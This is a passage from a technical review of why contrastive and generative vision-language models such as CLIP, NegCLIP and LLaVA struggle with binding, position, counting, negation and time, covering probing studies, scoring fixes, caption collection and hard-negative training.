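GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, matched people on two-dimensional spatial reasoning, while the other five systems were 7 to 17 points behind. All six still counted less accurately than people. Astra counted better with tools that let it point to each object before adding them up.

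Counting scores are much lower on a different benchmark. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) consists of questions that three people had each answered correctly, such as how many eggs some trays can hold. Astra had the best counting score of eight models, at 27.5%, even though a model got credit for a question if any of its three attempts was right.

The score is low partly because Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably. Suppose a model gets 826 of 1,000 counting questions right. If the researchers remove 760 of the questions it got right, it will have 66 right answers among the remaining 240, or 27.5%. The benchmark shows that current models still fail on questions people find easy, but it doesn't measure how often models miscount in general.

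*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes several unusual counting tasks, such as counting tangled loops. None of the six models got any of the five loop questions right, while all three human participants got them all right. To count tangled loops, a model has to follow each line through the crossings, so a failure doesn't show that it can't count separate objects. Across all 17 tasks, the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, compared with 96.1% for people.

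Success with "left of" doesn't extend to every spatial task either. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 50.0% on a spatial imagery task, compared with about 79% for people in an earlier study.

#### Time and negation

Questions about events across several images remain harder for models than the single-image test of "before" and "after". *Burn After Reading* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models on inferring how events relate in time and on putting sentences or images in order, and found a substantial gap between the models and people. *FewMMBench* (2026) lists questions about what happened before or next in a series of images among its hardest tasks, and concludes that scale, prompting or tuning alone won't easily solve them.

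More recent video results are better, although the questions test more than the order of events. On the questions used by Rasheed and colleagues, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.6 and Astra 74.3, compared with 82.6 for people.

It is less clear how well frontier models handle negation, because neither Rasheed and colleagues nor Su and colleagues tested it as a separate ability. *Evaluating and Enhancing Negation Comprehension in Remote Sensing MLLMs* (2026) describes negation as a weakness of powerful models, but its general evidence comes from NegVQA, which tested older ones. Cai and colleagues also find that vision-language models have trouble with negation when answering questions about images, and that better prompting helps. Without scores for the current frontier models, we can't assume that they still fail as GPT-4o did or that they have caught up with people.

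### How far "scale can't help" holds

The claim is strongest for dual encoders trained on web captions. OpenCLIP showed no clear improvement on position or time when its training data grew 25-fold, from 80 million to two billion captions. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that a scaling law is a hypothesis and could fail at much larger scales. A flat trend is especially hard to extrapolate, because a model's score stays at chance until it begins to learn the task. Still, these results give no reason to expect that more of the same captions would soon help.

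The claim is weaker as an explanation of what the image encoder can learn. CLIP's encoder captured left and right even though its captions rarely stated them, and LLaVA-1.5 could use that information without any change to the encoder. At least for position, the missing words seem to have limited what CLIP linked to language more than what its encoder captured.

For the best generative models, we can't separate the effects of scale and better data. Their developers haven't published the training data, so Qwen2-VL's 98.3% score on position could come from a stronger language model, many examples that state positions, or both. Kamath and colleagues say it is difficult to draw conclusions from these models. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train generative models of several sizes on the same data, then repeat the training with more captions that state position, number, absence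 and time.

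## Finding where the information is lost

On the What'sUp furniture photographs, CLIP's matching score could not distinguish left from right, but LLaVA-1.5 could, using the same image encoder. A model can therefore fail a matching test even when one of its parts contains the necessary information. Information can be lost in three places, and there is a separate test for each.

| Place | What would have gone wrong | Test |
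|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | The embedding of a red cube and a blue sphere doesn't record which object is red | Train a linear probe on image embeddings to name the cube's colour |
| Text encoder | The embedding of "red cube and blue sphere" doesn't record it | Train the same kind of probe on caption embeddings |
| The match between them | Both embeddings record it, but cosine similarity doesn't bring the two records together | Freeze both encoders and change only how the model compares their outputs |

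### Probing each encoder separately

Koishigarina and colleagues ran all three tests on binding. They rendered scenes in the style of CLEVR, a set of computer-generated images of cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each scene has two different shapes in any of eight colours, and a caption such as "red cube and blue sphere". CLIP chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The probes identified an object's colour correctly for 96% of images and 100% of captions.

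They repeated the tests with coloured animals. In an existing set, the animal on the left was always blue or covered in grass and the one on the right was always red or stone, so a probe could predict the colour from the animal's position. The team rendered 88,704 new images without this shortcut. The probes still reached 95% on images and 100% on captions, but matching stayed at 50%.

The paper compares the probes with a chance level of one in eight, which is too low a baseline for binding. A model that encodes both colours in a scene, but not which object has which, can guess between the two. It would always be right when the objects share a colour, which happens in one CLEVR scene in eight. Its accuracy would be 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/2, or about 56%.

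The researchers set an even higher baseline with control encoders, trained from scratch to list the colours in a scene without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders scored 66% for images and 85% for captions, so the encoders kept some binding information that their training did not require. CLIP scores well above both baselines, but a score of 85% on captions would be very weak evidence that training had taught an encoder to link colours to objects.

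The appendix explains that the researchers tested the probe on new combinations of two coloured objects, although the main text says that each pairing of colour and object belongs to only one part of the data. A brown cube might appear beside a blue sphere in training and beside a red cylinder in the test. The training scenes have to include some brown cubes, because otherwise the probe would have no examples of the answer "brown".

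Caption probes stayed above 80% with up to ten objects. The image probes dropped more in crowded scenes, partly because a probe got credit for a scene only if it got every cube's colour right. With three cubes, a probe that got each colour right 85% of the time would score 61%.

#### Conjunctive search

Another test is to determine whether an image full of green spheres and red cubes also contains a red sphere. This is a conjunctive search, because the target shares its colour with some objects and its shape with others, and only the combination is unique. Koishigarina and colleagues adapted it from *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models Through the Lens of the Binding Problem* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024), which used it to test models that answer in text.

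For each number of objects, Koishigarina and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings of 800 images and tested it on 100 more. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects. CLIP itself did no better than chance at choosing between a caption that mentioned the red sphere and one that didn't. A classifier trained on the outputs of a CLIP model with random weights was also at chance, so the first classifier's accuracy depends on what CLIP learned in training.

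An embedding that stored exact totals could give the same answer without binding color to shape, since a red sphere makes the red objects outnumber the cubes by one. With 35 objects, this would require far more precise counting than CLIP achieves elsewhere, so binding is the more likely explanation.

### Repairing the match with one matrix

If both encoders record which object is red, they may simply record it in different directions of the embedding space. To test this, Koishigarina and colleagues inserted a matrix *A* between the image embedding *x* and the caption embedding *y*:

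$$
s(x,y)=x^{\top}A\,y
$$

When *A* is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary similarity. Other matrices can compare each number in the caption embedding with any number in the image embedding.

A made-up example shows how this can help. Suppose the embeddings of a scene and its caption lie mostly along a direction *w*, which represents the words "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere" in any order. The image encoder also puts a weight of 0.3 on a direction *u* if the cube is red and −0.3 if it is blue. The text encoder does the same with a direction *v* at right angles to *u*. The correct caption and the one with "red" and "blue" swapped both have a similarity of 0.91 to the image, because the parts that record which color goes with which shape are at right angles and contribute nothing. Applying a matrix that keeps *w* and turns *v* into *u* to the caption embeddings raises the correct caption's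 similarity to 1.00 and lowers the swapped caption's to 0.82.

The team called this method LABCLIP. They started *A* as the identity matrix and trained it with CLIP's contrastive loss, adding swapped captions as hard negatives and keeping both encoders frozen. Matching accuracy rose from 58% to 95% on the CLEVR scenes and from 50% to 94% on the new animal scenes. Training all of CLIP brought both to 100%, but that meant adjusting 428 million parameters instead of the matrix's about 590,000.

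The probes support this explanation. On CLEVR, the weights of the image probes and the caption probes had a cosine similarity of 0.20, so the two encoders stored colour bindings in largely different directions. After the matrix transformed the caption embeddings, the similarity rose to 0.75.

#### How far the repair carries

The evidence is weaker for photographs. LABCLIP raised a smaller CLIP model's score on SugarCrepe's swapped captions from 62% to 74%, but the blind captioner of Udandarao and colleagues scored 74% to 78% on those swaps without access to the images, so LABCLIP could also be using cues in the captions. CLIP's image embeddings all lie in one region of the space, as the modality gap shows, so they share a common component. The matrix can use that component to favour captions that sound right, whatever the image. This wouldn't help on CLEVR, where the swapped caption is just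 as sensible as the right one.

The repair also lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, from 56% to 46% after training on COCO captions and to 51% after training on a web collection. Linear probes on the image embeddings were unaffected, because the matrix changes only the caption embeddings.

Learning to match colours to objects did not help with position, and the What'sUp score stayed at 31%. When the researchers instead trained the matrix on half of the spatial examples, using captions with the wrong position as hard negatives, it scored 54% on the other half of What'sUp. The embeddings therefore contain some information about position, but the matrix has to be trained on examples of position to extract it. The 54% may overstate how well the method works, because the training and test photographs came from the same small collection.

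Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, tested a score with the same formula on a harder transfer. They trained the matrix on ColorSwap, a set of image pairs whose captions swap colours between objects, and tested it on Winoground. The group score rose by at most 0.75 points, so a matrix that repairs colour binding in one set of scenes does not repair word order in general.

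### The text encoder as the bottleneck

*Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) places the main loss of information on the text side. Koishigarina and colleagues cite it among the evidence that CLIP's text encoder has trouble with negation, position and number. Their own caption probes scored up to 100%, which seems to contradict that paper, but the captions contained only short phrases such as "red cube" joined by "and". A text encoder could keep those phrases distinct and still lose who is chasing whom in a longer sentence.

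A tester can check this without images by training a decoder to reconstruct each caption from its embedding. If the decoder produces the swapped caption as often as the correct one, the embedding may not contain the difference between them, in which case no scoring rule can recover it.

Search results give a less direct test of where information is lost. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, altered 190 queries and compared the resulting rankings of about a million video frames. Cutting a query down to its nouns or keywords changed the ranking more than shuffling its words did. This fits bag-of-words behaviour, in which word order matters little, but it doesn't show where word order is lost, because a ranking depends on the text encoder, the image encoder and the way their outputs are compared.

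#### Separating the nouns from the rest of the caption

Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, found a way to measure what a caption embedding contains beyond the objects it names. For a query about objects A and B, they split the embedding *y* into a mixture of the embeddings of "a A" and "a B" and a remainder *r* at right angles to both. The similarity to an image *x* then splits in the same way:

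$$
x\cdot y=\alpha\,(x\cdot y_A)+\beta\,(x\cdot y_B)+x\cdot r
$$

The first two terms add up the evidence for each object. In CLIP, *α* and *β* were almost equal for every two-object query, including "neither A nor B". Any difference between "neither" and "and" must therefore come from *r*.

When images were ranked for "no A", the full score had an AUC of 12%, where chance is 50%, but the term *r* alone reached 68%. The text encoder had encoded the negation, but the evidence for the object outweighed it. Giving *r* more weight in the full score raised the AUC to about 66%.

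For "neither A nor B", *r* alone had an AUC of 17%, so giving it more weight would make the results worse. Alshehri and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of failure, in which *r* points the wrong way. But reversing the ranking would make it right 83% of the time, so even here the text encoder may have kept useful information that the similarity score misuses.

### The argument that no embedding space can work

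*Is CLIP ideal?* blames neither encoder. It argues that the fault lies in representing images and captions as single vectors of length 1 and comparing them by cosine similarity, so that retraining or re-projecting the embeddings cannot remove it. The paper sets four conditions for an ideal space:

1. Content: an image matches the names of the objects in it better than other names, and images of the same object are more alike than images of different objects.
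2. Binding: images of an object with different properties have different embeddings, as do scenes with swapped properties, and an image matches the name of a property better if the object has it.
3. Position: scenes that differ in arrangement have different embeddings, and scenes that share an arrangement are closer than scenes that don't.
4. Negation: "not a chair" is further from "chair" than other texts are, and it matches an image of a chair less well than other texts do. "Not a chair" and "not a penguin" are closer together than "chair" and "penguin".

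According to the abstract, no space can meet any two of these conditions. The proofs are meant to show only that meeting the first rules out each of the other three.

#### The proof for binding

Let *c*₁ to *c*_M be the embeddings of images of single objects. An image of objects 1 and 2 should be close to *c*₁ and *c*₂ and far from the rest, so the proof chooses the unit vector *z* that maximises

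$$
z\cdot c_1+z\cdot c_2-\sum_{j=3}^{M}z\cdot c_j
= z\cdot\Big(2c_1+2c_2-\sum_{j=1}^{M}c_j\Big)
$$

If all *M* vectors add up to zero, the best *z* points along *c*₁ + *c*₂. The embedding of a scene is then the sum of the embeddings of its objects, scaled to length 1.

Next, the proof assumes that a property moves an object's embedding slightly towards the property's own text embedding. A red cube becomes (1 − *δ*) cube + *p* red, where *δ* is small. The number *p* is the same for every object that has no typical colour. A red cube and a blue sphere, before scaling, then add up to

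$$
(1-\delta)(\text{cube}+\text{sphere})+p\,\text{red}+q\,\text{blue}
$$

A blue cube and a red sphere give exactly the same sum, so the two scenes have the same embedding.

#### Which premises real encoders violate

The premise that the object vectors add up to zero is doubtful. The paper justifies it by saying that random vectors in many dimensions are spread out evenly, but the sum of *M* random unit vectors has a length of about √*M*. For 100 objects that is 10, while 2*c*₁ + 2*c*₂ has a length of about 2.8. The binding is still lost, because the extra term would be the same for both scenes.

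The proof's main weakness is that it assumes more than its conditions require. The first condition requires only that some similarities be larger than others, but the proof uses only the vector that maximises a particular sum. It also assumes that "red" shifts every object's vector in the same direction.

An encoder can avoid both by adding a small part to a scene's embedding that represents which property belongs to which object. Suppose this part has a weight of 0.3 and lies at right angles to all the object and property vectors. The similarity between the red cube with the blue sphere and the blue cube with the red sphere then falls from 1 to 0.91. The other similarities all shrink by the same factor, so their order doesn't change, and the space meets both conditions. The paper checks that random noise doesn't separate swapped scenes, but the direction an encoder learns for a pairing isn't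 random.

CLIP evidently has something like this extra part, because the image probes could not have reached 96% if swapped scenes had the same embedding. The learned matrix also raised matching to 95% by re-projecting the embeddings, a method the paper says cannot work.

The other proofs have the same weakness. The proof about position uses three images. In the first, a cup and a plate are on the left side of the frame, with the cup to the left of the plate. In the second, they are on the same side but in reverse order. In the third, they are in the original order but on the right side. The first image should be closer to each of the others than to an unrelated arrangement. In the proof, this is impossible because the maximisation gives the second and third images opposite position vectors. An encoder with a separate direction for each side and each order would meet the requirement, because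 the first image would share one direction with each of the others.

For negation, the maximisation makes "not a chair" the exact opposite of "chair", so "not a chair" and "not a penguin" are no closer than "chair" and "penguin". Negated captions would be closer to each other if they all also shared a "not" direction. CLIP has a rough version of this direction. Alshehri and colleagues report that the change from "X" to "not X" has a cosine similarity of 0.62 across objects.

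The paper does describe the ordinary similarity score well. Alshehri and colleagues found that CLIP's score for a two-object query follows the average of its scores for the separate objects. *Is CLIP ideal?* also reports that the similarity between a COCO image and the name of an object in it falls as the image contains more objects. Beyond six to eight objects, the names match the image about as well as they match random noise.

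### Changing the comparison

The paper's own remedy keeps the vectors that CLIP computes for separate image patches and words. It compares every word with every patch to make a table of similarities, which a small neural network turns into a score. Words such as "left of" and "not" don't correspond to any patch, so the method replaces their rows in the table with fixed random patterns that the network learns to recognise.

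When trained on COCO images, this method raised CLIP's What'sUp score from 30.5% to 63.7%. A version trained on synthetic scenes scored 62.6% with the fixed patterns and 48.6% without them. After the same synthetic training, a small network that received only the two pooled embeddings (the single vectors that CLIP normally compares) scored no better than chance. The method needs a list of the special words, and accuracy on a test of flower species fell from 67.7% to 43.7%.

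#### Matching phrases to parts of the image

Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, changed the comparison without any training. They cut each image into overlapping crops and each caption into phrases. "A black cat and a white dog" gives "black cat", "white dog" and the whole caption. If *v*ᵢ is the embedding of crop *i* and *l*ⱼ that of phrase *j*, the score for *M* phrases is

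$$
s=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_i\,(v_i\cdot l_j)
$$

So each phrase counts only where it fits best. The researchers tested this on pairs of synthetic scenes that differ only in a swap, using Winoground's scoring method. The table gives group scores (%) for CLIP and the largest SigLIP 2 model.

| Model and comparison | Colour | Size | Material | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, whole image | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
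| CLIP, crops and phrases | 76.5 | 4.7 | 15.7 | 2.5 |
| SigLIP 2, whole image | 6.0 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| SigLIP 2, crops and phrases | 96.2 | 18.1 | 91.7 | 19.7 |
| Chance | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

The gains on colour are large, but we can infer little from them about what the embedding of the whole image contains. The encoder processes each crop separately, so it only has to recognise a black cat in a picture of a cat. Showing the objects one at a time removes the binding problem. It may also be why the method fails on size and quantity, because a crop of one object doesn't show its size relative to the other object or how many objects there are.

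Miranda and colleagues then trained a small transformer on COCO captions to compare CLIP's patch and word vectors, leaving the encoders frozen. This raised the average group score on the synthetic scenes from 1.4% to 15.1% for CLIP and from 8.5% to 30.0% for Perception Encoder, a newer model. Only Perception Encoder's new score is better than guessing. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same captions gave 1.4% for CLIP and 8.3% for Perception Encoder. The same transformer did no better when it received only the pooled embeddings, so the improvement came from the patch and word vectors rather than the extra parameters.

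#### Removing what the captions share

A group score near zero can have a simpler cause than a complete failure of binding. In the earlier made-up Winoground example, each photo scored higher with the right caption (0.31 to 0.30 and 0.27 to 0.26), but the first photo scored higher than the second with either caption.

Anudeep and Poddar call the cause shared-content interference. The first photo is closer to what the two captions have in common. Let *m* be the average of the two caption embeddings and *d* half of their difference. Because both captions have length 1, *m* and *d* are at right angles. For the first caption, the difference between the scores of images *x*₀ and *x*₁ is

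$$
(x_0-x_1)\cdot m+(x_0-x_1)\cdot d
$$

Only the second term depends on how the captions differ. The researchers remove the part of each image embedding that lies along *m* and scale the rest back to length 1. In the example, before scaling, this leaves the first photo with scores of 0.005 and −0.005 and the second with −0.005 and 0.005, so all four comparisons are correct. The removal never changes which caption scores higher for a given image. The researchers prove that, after the removal, every example that passes the text test also passes the group test.

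On Winoground, this raised the smaller CLIP model's group score from 9% to 31%, and five models gained 21 to 27 points. It also raised the group score expected from guessing from 16.7% to 25%, because the new group score equals the old text score. The largest CLIP model tested reached 28.25%, which is within the range of guessing on 400 examples. Most of the improvement comes from removing a handicap, and what remains shows how weakly these models respond to word order.

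The method needs both captions in advance, so it is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it. Removing the average of an unrelated pair of captions lowered the group score to 7%.

#### Applying the logic outside the model

Alshehri and colleagues handle the logic of a query outside the similarity score, much as SpaceVLM and NAES do for negation. CLIP estimates the evidence for each object separately, and a program combines the estimates according to "and", "or" or "not". For "no X", the score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the evidence for X. With ordinary scoring, CLIP ranked an image without the object above one with it only 11% of the time, and five versions fine-tuned on altered or negated captions did so 9% to 19% of the time. With 1 − *p*, CLIP did so 89% of the time.

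That last figure is just the inverse of CLIP's ability to detect objects. The approach works when the model recognises the parts and the rule for combining them can be written as a program. Alshehri and colleagues tested it only on queries with one or two objects.

### What a successful probe shows

A successful probe shows that the encoder keeps at least some of the information, but not that the model can handle pairings absent from its training data. In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2024), Lewis, Nayak and colleagues held out whole pairings so that, for example, no training scene contained a brown cube. Koishigarina and colleagues report that a fine-tuned CLIP scored 0.25% on that test and LABCLIP 1.29%. When they reshuffled the same scenes so that every pairing appeared in training, LABCLIP scored 94.3%.

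Their example of the test offers five captions, so guessing would score 20%. Scores so far below chance suggest that the models had learned to reject any pairing that was never correct in training. The evidence that CLIP binds colours to objects therefore concerns colour-object pairings that were seen in training but appear in new combinations with each other.

A successful probe also does not show that any other part of the system uses the information. Campbell and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 did poorly on conjunctive search, although a linear classifier could find the red sphere from the output of the same kind of CLIP image encoder. The classifier had 800 labelled images for each number of objects and only one question to answer, whereas LLaVA had to work out from a question's wording which part of the encoder's output was relevant.

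A failed probe is harder to interpret. Anudeep and Poddar trained a small neural network to judge whether a SugarCrepe caption matched its image, using only the pooled embedding of each. It scored 50.0% on swapped objects and 51.5% on swapped attributes, where guessing would give 50%, and they concluded that pooled embeddings can't be used to tell swapped captions apart. But the network may have had too little training data to find the information, even if the embeddings contained it. SugarCrepe has only 245 swapped-object examples, and the researchers set aside a fifth of the images for testing. The network also had to learn how image embeddings relate to caption embeddings, while each of Koishigarina and colleagues' probes only had to name one object's colour from one embedding.

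## Changing the captions or the training

The learned matrix and the other new ways of comparing embeddings can recover only information the encoders have recorded. To make a model record more information, or link more of it to words, developers can train it on different captions or change what training rewards.

### Asking people for what they leave out

The pragmatic account predicts that people will report the missing details once they have a reason to. Kamath and colleagues tested this by having paid online workers describe the same 100 COCO images under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing projects: COCO, LLaVA-1.5, and PixMo, the collection of spoken descriptions used to train Molmo. The researchers wrote the fourth set and asked for position, number, absence and time.

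Workers had to write at least eight words and could write as many more as they needed. They didn't know that the researchers would later pay them for any extra time, so they still had a reason to be brief. The researchers then counted the captions that actually expressed each kind of information, and the table gives the number out of 100.

| Kind of information | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's instructions | PixMo's instructions | New instructions |
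|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Number | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Absence | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

For the same images, captions that mention absence rose from 2 to 52, and captions that mention time rose from 2 to 44. People evidently can describe absence and time but usually choose not to.

The COCO figure for time is a poor baseline because COCO's instructions tell workers not to describe what might have happened before or might happen next. But LLaVA-1.5's and PixMo's instructions, which ask for counts and positions, produced no more mentions of time than COCO's did.

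The new instructions worked less well for position. The increase from 8 to 14 could be due to chance, and LLaVA-1.5's and PixMo's instructions both did slightly better. Workers who had to cover four topics may have dropped the one they found least important.

Kamath and colleagues conclude that asking for one kind of information in captions doesn't produce the other kinds. This is mostly right, although PixMo's instructions produced 12 mentions of absence, more than chance would explain.

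#### Why longer captions are not enough

In another test, workers followed COCO's instructions but had to write at least 50 words for each of the first 50 images. Ten captions mentioned position and 25 mentioned number, about twice the earlier rates. None mentioned absence or time. The result for time again reflects COCO's ban, but the published description of the instructions doesn't discourage mentioning absence. With 50 captions, the true rate for absence could be as high as 6%.

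When people have to write longer captions, they seem to add more of what they already tend to mention. To get captions that say what is absent from an image, a developer has to ask for that information.

Collecting such captions is expensive. The study paid $15 an hour, so if a careful caption took two minutes, a million captions would cost $500,000. Captioning all of LAION's two billion images at that rate would cost a billion dollars.

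### Whether such captions improve a model

Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to build a large training set with their instructions, so they ran a smaller experiment on counting with existing data. Their instructions had produced counts in 39% of captions. To match that share, they combined 9,000 questions from TallyQA, a dataset of questions about how many objects an image shows, with 17,138 examples from LLaVA-1.5's own training data. They fine-tuned one copy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on this mixture and, as a control, another on the same number of examples from its own training data alone, 6.9% of which involved counting.

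Accuracy on the simplified CountBench test was 49.8% before fine-tuning, 50.7% for the control and 54.4% for the mixture. The paper reports 48.9% for the original model in its main results and doesn't explain the difference. The mixture beat the control by 3.7 points, or about 19 of the 507 images, and some of that gap could be chance.

The experiment may also overstate how well the method works. TallyQA's questions are directly about number, and the researchers took 1,000 examples for each count from 2 to 10. In the captioning study, most of the numbers people wrote were "two", so captions with the same overall share of counts would give a model far fewer examples of seven or eight objects.

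#### Dense captions written by people

PixMo is the closest to a large-scale version of this approach, since its annotators talked about each image for a full minute. Training on PixMo may help explain why Molmo beat LLaVA-1.5 at counting, although the models differ in other ways too.

Dense captions probably help a generative model more than a contrastive one. A generative model learning to write a caption has to predict every word, including "left" and "seven". Kamath and colleagues observe that people usually mention position or number after the main subject, and a contrastive model can often identify the caption from the subject alone.

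### Letting a machine rewrite the captions

A cheaper option is recaptioning, in which a model writes new captions for existing images. This can improve general performance. *Towards Reporting Bias in Visual-Language Datasets* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier study in which CLIP learned more from captions written by the model BLIP than from the original web captions.

Recaptioning helps less with the details that people omit. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned SigLIP on CC3M, a set of about three million web images, using machine-written captions that describe objects and their properties more fully. SigLIP's average score on SugarCrepe rose from 79.5% to 81.7%. They didn't run the same fine-tuning with the original captions, so some of the gain may come from the additional training.

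A captioning model repeats the bias because it learned to write from human text. It describes what people would describe unless it is told to include more. Even then, it may get the details wrong, as GPT-4 often did with counts and positions in LLaVA-1.5's data. Kamath and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, in which models that get such details wrong write poor training data for the next models.

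An independent check can catch some of these errors. For instance, checking the numbers in captions with an object detector made them reliable enough to teach CLIP to count. But detectors can't check everything, and even accurate captions can give a contrastive model the wrong training signal. Sammani and colleagues point out that a generated caption with a negation may be true of many images in the collection, while training treats only one of them as a match.

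#### BiAug: changing the picture to fit the caption

Wu and colleagues avoid part of the accuracy problem by editing the image as well as the caption. Their method, BiAug, works as follows:

1. A language model reads the caption and lists up to five objects that the image might show. An object detector looks for them and discards any it can't find. This can recover objects that the caption never mentioned.
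2. For each remaining object, the language model invents a colour, a shape, a material or another property, along with a contrasting alternative. It adds each version to the caption. From "a very typical bus station", for example, it makes one caption with a double-decker bus and another with a single-deck bus.
3. An image generator erases the object and redraws it to match each caption.

The language model doesn't need any information about what the real bus looked like, because the generator draws a new one. The two edited images also serve as hard negatives for each other, as do their captions.

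BiAug produced 922,000 new image-caption pairs from about 288,000 images in CC3M. The researchers kept 586,000 of these pairs after discarding objects that the detector was unsure about. They fine-tuned one CLIP model on the original and new pairs, and another on the original pairs alone for the same number of steps.

BiAug put the right image first for 35.6% of COCO captions, compared with 34.6% for ordinary fine-tuning and 33.1% for the original CLIP. It also did better on all four parts of ARO. Its scores on the tests of properties and relations rose as the researchers added data, while those for ordinary fine-tuning did not. Without the filtering step, BiAug's scores fell markedly on every part of ARO, so errors by the detector or the generator can undo the benefit.

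BiAug mainly teaches a model to recognise properties. When an image has one boat and no other coloured object, a bag of words is enough to match it to "a red boat" rather than "a blue boat", because only the colour word differs. The method doesn't cover number, position or absence. Wu and colleagues describe it as expensive because it runs a large language model and an image generator on every example.

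### NegCLIP: adding wrong captions to the batch

Instead of making captions more complete, developers can make them harder to tell apart. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this with NegCLIP, which they fine-tuned from CLIP on COCO:

1. For every caption, a program writes a wrong version by swapping two nouns, adjectives, adverbs or longer phrases. "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" becomes "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water".
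2. CLIP compares all the training images with one another. For each image in a batch, the program picks one of its three nearest neighbours and adds it, with its right and wrong captions.
3. The model compares each image with all the right and wrong captions in the enlarged batch. In the other direction, it compares only the right captions with the images, because a wrong caption has no image of its own.

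Using the earlier notation, with *y*ⱼ′ for the wrong version of caption *y*ⱼ, the first of these two comparisons gives the loss

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{image to text}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}+e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j'}\right)}
$$

A bag-of-words model can't bring this loss below 0.69, because it gives *y*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ′ the same score.

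On ARO, NegCLIP raised average accuracy on relations from 59% to 80%, while ordinary fine-tuning on COCO raised it to 64%. NegCLIP also raised accuracy on properties from 62% to 71%, and accuracy at picking the unscrambled caption from 46% to 86% on COCO and from 59% to 91% on Flickr30K.

#### Which relations improved

The average for relations hides large differences. The table gives accuracy (%) on some of the more common relations, where guessing would give 50%.

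| Relation | CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| wearing | 47 | 88 | 99 |
| on | 52 | 58 | 86 |
| in front of | 54 | 70 | 75 |
| behind | 56 | 34 | 29 |
| under | 64 | 54 | 43 |
| to the left of | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| to the right of | 49 | 50 | 50 |

NegCLIP improved most where the wrong caption is absurd, such as "the shirt is wearing the man". It did not improve on left and right, where both captions usually sound sensible and only the image shows which is correct. We would expect this if much of the improvement came from learning which sentences are plausible.

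The results for "in front of" and "behind" suggest another shortcut, which is scoring captions higher when they name the nearer object first. A model that does this would tend to be right about "in front of" and wrong about "behind". Ordinary fine-tuning, which used no wrong captions, produced the same pattern, so the shortcut may come from how people write COCO captions.

#### What NegCLIP loses

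Yuksekgonul and colleagues report no substantial loss on ordinary tasks, but later work reports losses. Pham and colleagues found that NegCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for the CLIP model it started from. *Decoupled Global-Local Alignment for Improving Compositional Understanding* (2025) states that training for binding and relations often reduces general ability.

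### When a model rejects correct rewordings

NegCLIP's gains could also come from a tendency to reject any altered caption. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, tested for this by adding a hard positive for each image. They built two test sets:

- In 27,443 examples, a word or phrase changes. For "cutting board next to pan", the wrong caption has "far from" and the hard positive has "near".
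- In 28,748 examples from ARO, the order changes. For "the crouched cat and the open door", the wrong caption is "the open cat and the crouched door", and the hard positive is "the open door and the crouched cat".

A model passes an example if it scores both true captions above the wrong one. A model that guessed at random would pass a third of the time, because the wrong caption is equally likely to rank first, second or third. The researchers call a model brittle on an example if it ranks the wrong caption between the two true ones, which would also happen a third of the time by chance.

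The table gives results as percentages. "Original" is the share of examples in which the model scores the original caption higher than the wrong one, as in earlier benchmarks. DAC-LLM is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on wrong captions and on several captions per image written by a language model. The researchers trained the last two models themselves.

| Model | Replaced words: original | Replaced words: both true captions | Replaced words: brittle | Changed order: original | Changed order: both true captions | Changed order: brittle |
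|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 | 60.5 | 49.6 | 21.7 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 21.5 | 70.9 | 56.7 | 26.4 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 | 72.0 | 61.1 | 21.6 |
| Hard negatives only | 73.9 | 55.7 | 21.0 | 74.3 | 60.5 | 25.1 |
| Hard negatives and positives | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 | 73.2 | 61.1 | 22.9 |
| Chance | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

DAC-LLM is the clearest case of oversensitivity. On replaced words, its accuracy was 26 points higher than CLIP's when the test had only one true caption, but only two points higher when the test added a reworded true caption and both had to rank above the wrong one. DAC-LLM ranked the original above the wrong caption in 87.6% of examples, but ranked both true captions above it in only 48.9%. So in 38.7% of examples, only the reworded caption ranked below the wrong one. Only the original did in 1.4%.

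NegCLIP kept more of its advantage. Its lead over CLIP shrank from 7.0 to 5.3 points on replaced words and from 10.4 to 7.1 points on changed order. Part of NegCLIP's improvement is therefore oversensitivity, but most of it remained in this test.

The paper emphasises how far each model's accuracy drops when the second true caption is added. This can be misleading, because a model that guessed would drop from 50% to 33.3%, or 16.7 points. CLIP's drops of 14.9 and 10.9 points are smaller than that, while DAC-LLM's drop of 38.7 points is far larger.

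#### Why it happens

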